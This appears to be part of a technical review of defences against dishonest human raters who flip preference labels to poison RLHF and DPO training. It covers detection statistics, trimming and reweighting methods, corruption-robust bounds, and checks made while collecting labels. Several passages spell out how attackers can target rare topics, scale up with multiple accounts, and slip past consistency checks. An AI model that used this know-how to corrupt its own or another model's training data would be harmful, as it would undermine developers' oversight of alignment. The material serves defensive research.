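An honest rater picks the lower-scoring answer 38% of the time when the two answers' scores differ by 0.5, 27% when they differ by 1 and 5% when they differ by 3. A single unexpected choice therefore looks the same whether the rater lied or had an unusual preference.

Usually fewer than half of the labels are flipped, which makes the flips harder to catch. If 5% are flipped, a label that favours the lower-reward response is more likely false than honest only when the reward gap exceeds 2.9. On closer pairs the best guess is that every label is honest, so the test misses every flip (own calculation). Identifying all the flips in a dataset requires gaps that grow with the natural logarithm of its size, which is about 10 for 20,000 labels, and few pairs have gaps that large.

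Dishonest raters are easier to detect from many labels. Over 100 pairs whose answers differ in score by 0.5, an honest rater picks the lower-scoring answer about 38 times, and a rater who always reverses their honest choice picks it about 62 times. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference (own calculation). However, the developer needs good estimates of the score differences, and a rater who lies on only a few pairs would still go unnoticed.

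### Removing the labels that could do most harm

A developer can limit damage without trying to identify false labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* ranks preference pairs by how much flipping their labels would change training. Trim-K removes the K highest-ranked pairs, and Soft-Trim-K reduces their weight. The ranking doesn't depend on the labels, so an attacker who only flips labels cannot change it.

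With metadata weights, the ranking would have to multiply each pair's potential effect by its weight (own derivation). The defence would then tend to delete the labels to which the scheme gives the most weight, and the attacker could influence the ranking through the metadata.

The researchers tested a simplified form of DPO on 160,000 pairs and flipped 30% of the labels. They measured the distance between the resulting model's choices and those of a model trained on clean data. When the flips fell on the highest-ranked pairs, the distance was 0.155 with DPO, 0.064 with Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 with Trim-K. Trim-K helped much less against an attacker who chose flips to reach a particular target, reducing the distance from 0.130 to 0.118 when added to a penalty on large changes to the model.

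Trim-K discarded 48,000 pairs in these tests, including honestly labelled ones. Its guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips, and overestimating K to be safe discards even more pairs. With fewer flips in the data, the loss of good labels could outweigh the protection.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, instead learn weights from a small trusted dataset. They estimate how giving each training label slightly more weight would change the model's performance on the trusted examples, and adjust the weights accordingly. Raters cannot raise these weights by clicking faster or claiming more confidence.

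One test mixed human preferences with up to 10,000 examples that the Arena website had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The flagged examples reduced performance under ordinary training, especially when they made up a large share of the data, and the learned weights restored it in almost all cases. The method learned from 3,000 trusted examples in this test, and it needs repeated training runs. Like a search with influence functions, it depends on the trusted examples covering the attacker's target (own inference).

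### Guarantees for corrupted data

Theorists have proved limits on how bad the final model can be when an attacker changes a share ε of the data. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2024) considers an attacker who sees the whole dataset and may alter both the labels and the material being compared. The method repeatedly fits the reward model to the share 1 − ε of labels that it predicts best. It then chooses a policy (the behaviour that reinforcement learning is meant to produce) that does well even under the least favourable reward model consistent with the data.

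The policy's shortfall from the best achievable reward depends on how well the data cover the possible behaviours. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a weight ratio of 10 turned 1% of dishonest labels into an effective share of 9.2%, assuming that the bounds carry over to weighted data (own calculation):

| What the data cover | How the bound grows with ε | Increase in the bound at a weight ratio of 10 |
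|---|---|---|
| Every direction in the feature space | Almost in proportion to ε | About 9 times |
| Mainly the behaviour of the best policy, by a weaker condition | As ε^(1/4) when ε is small | 1.7 times |
| Mainly the behaviour of the best policy, by a different condition | As √ε | 3 times |

The smaller increases in the lower rows are no advantage, because those bounds are already much larger when ε is small. With 1% corruption, ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1 and ε^(1/4) is 0.32. The full bounds also multiply these figures by factors that grow with the number of features and steps, so a developer cannot use them to work out how many dishonest raters a real project can tolerate.

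Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the results to several agents, each with its own preferences. They measure how much the agents could gain by changing their behaviour one at a time. This gain grows almost in proportion to ε when the data have full coverage, and as √ε when they cover only an equilibrium and the ways a single agent might depart from it. The first two of their three methods require too much computation to be practical in general. The third is practical because it aims for a weaker kind of equilibrium.

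Both papers assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, which excludes a neural network that learns its own features. Nika and colleagues know of no robust estimation method that would extend their approach beyond such models. The developer must also know ε or an upper limit on it. Honest labels must follow a single reward function, or one per agent, so a minority with different values counts as corruption. The coverage conditions can fail on a rare topic, where a few dishonest raters are most likely to succeed.

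### Checks while collecting labels

A developer who relies on ordinary accuracy tests may not notice that a defence is needed. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's data after randomly swapping some of the labels. The average score gap between better and worse answers halved when 16% of labels were swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, was a poor guide to how much the gap had shrunk.

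Having several people judge each pair protects clear comparisons well. If 5% of raters are dishonest and assignment is random, dishonest raters are the majority on 0.7% of pairs with three raters and 0.1% with five. Close comparisons benefit less. If 70% of honest raters prefer the better answer, a single label is wrong 33.5% of the time and the majority of three labels is wrong 26% of the time. Bringing that below 5% would take more than 20 labels per pair (own calculation). On a fixed budget, collecting three labels per pair also means covering a third as many pairs.

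Known-answer questions can expose a rater who lies often. Suppose honest raters miss 5% of them and the developer reviews anyone who misses at least four out of 20. This catches 71% of raters who lie on a fifth of all questions but only 4% of those who lie on 2%, and it wrongly flags 1.6% of honest raters (own calculation). Placing some known-answer questions on sensitive topics would help, because that is where a selective liar gives false answers. Such questions cannot test judgement on close calls, which have no agreed answer.

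Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items in a later session, rewording others and varying the order of the answers. They report that even raters who pass attention checks are sometimes inconsistent. Because checking everything would be expensive, they suggest repeating a small subset, though nobody yet knows how many repeats are enough. A deliberate liar can give the same false answer each time, so consistency checks are better at finding careless raters than malicious ones.

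Random assignment prevents attackers from choosing their targets. In the earlier example, a medical topic made up 2% of the data and an attacker needed 800 false labels to produce a tie. With randomly assigned tasks, the attacker would have to complete about 40,000 of them to see 800 medical pairs. If each account may do 500 tasks, that takes 80 accounts. At a weight ratio of 10, eight accounts would be enough (own calculation). Random assignment doesn't protect against chatbot users who write their own prompts, because they choose the topic.

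Limits per rater and per account work only if one person cannot easily pose as many. Allouah and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of 15 billion fake accounts in two years to illustrate the scale of disinformation campaigns. Checking identities makes each extra account more expensive, but it does not stop several real people from working together. It also requires collecting personal information and may drive away honest raters who want to stay anonymous.
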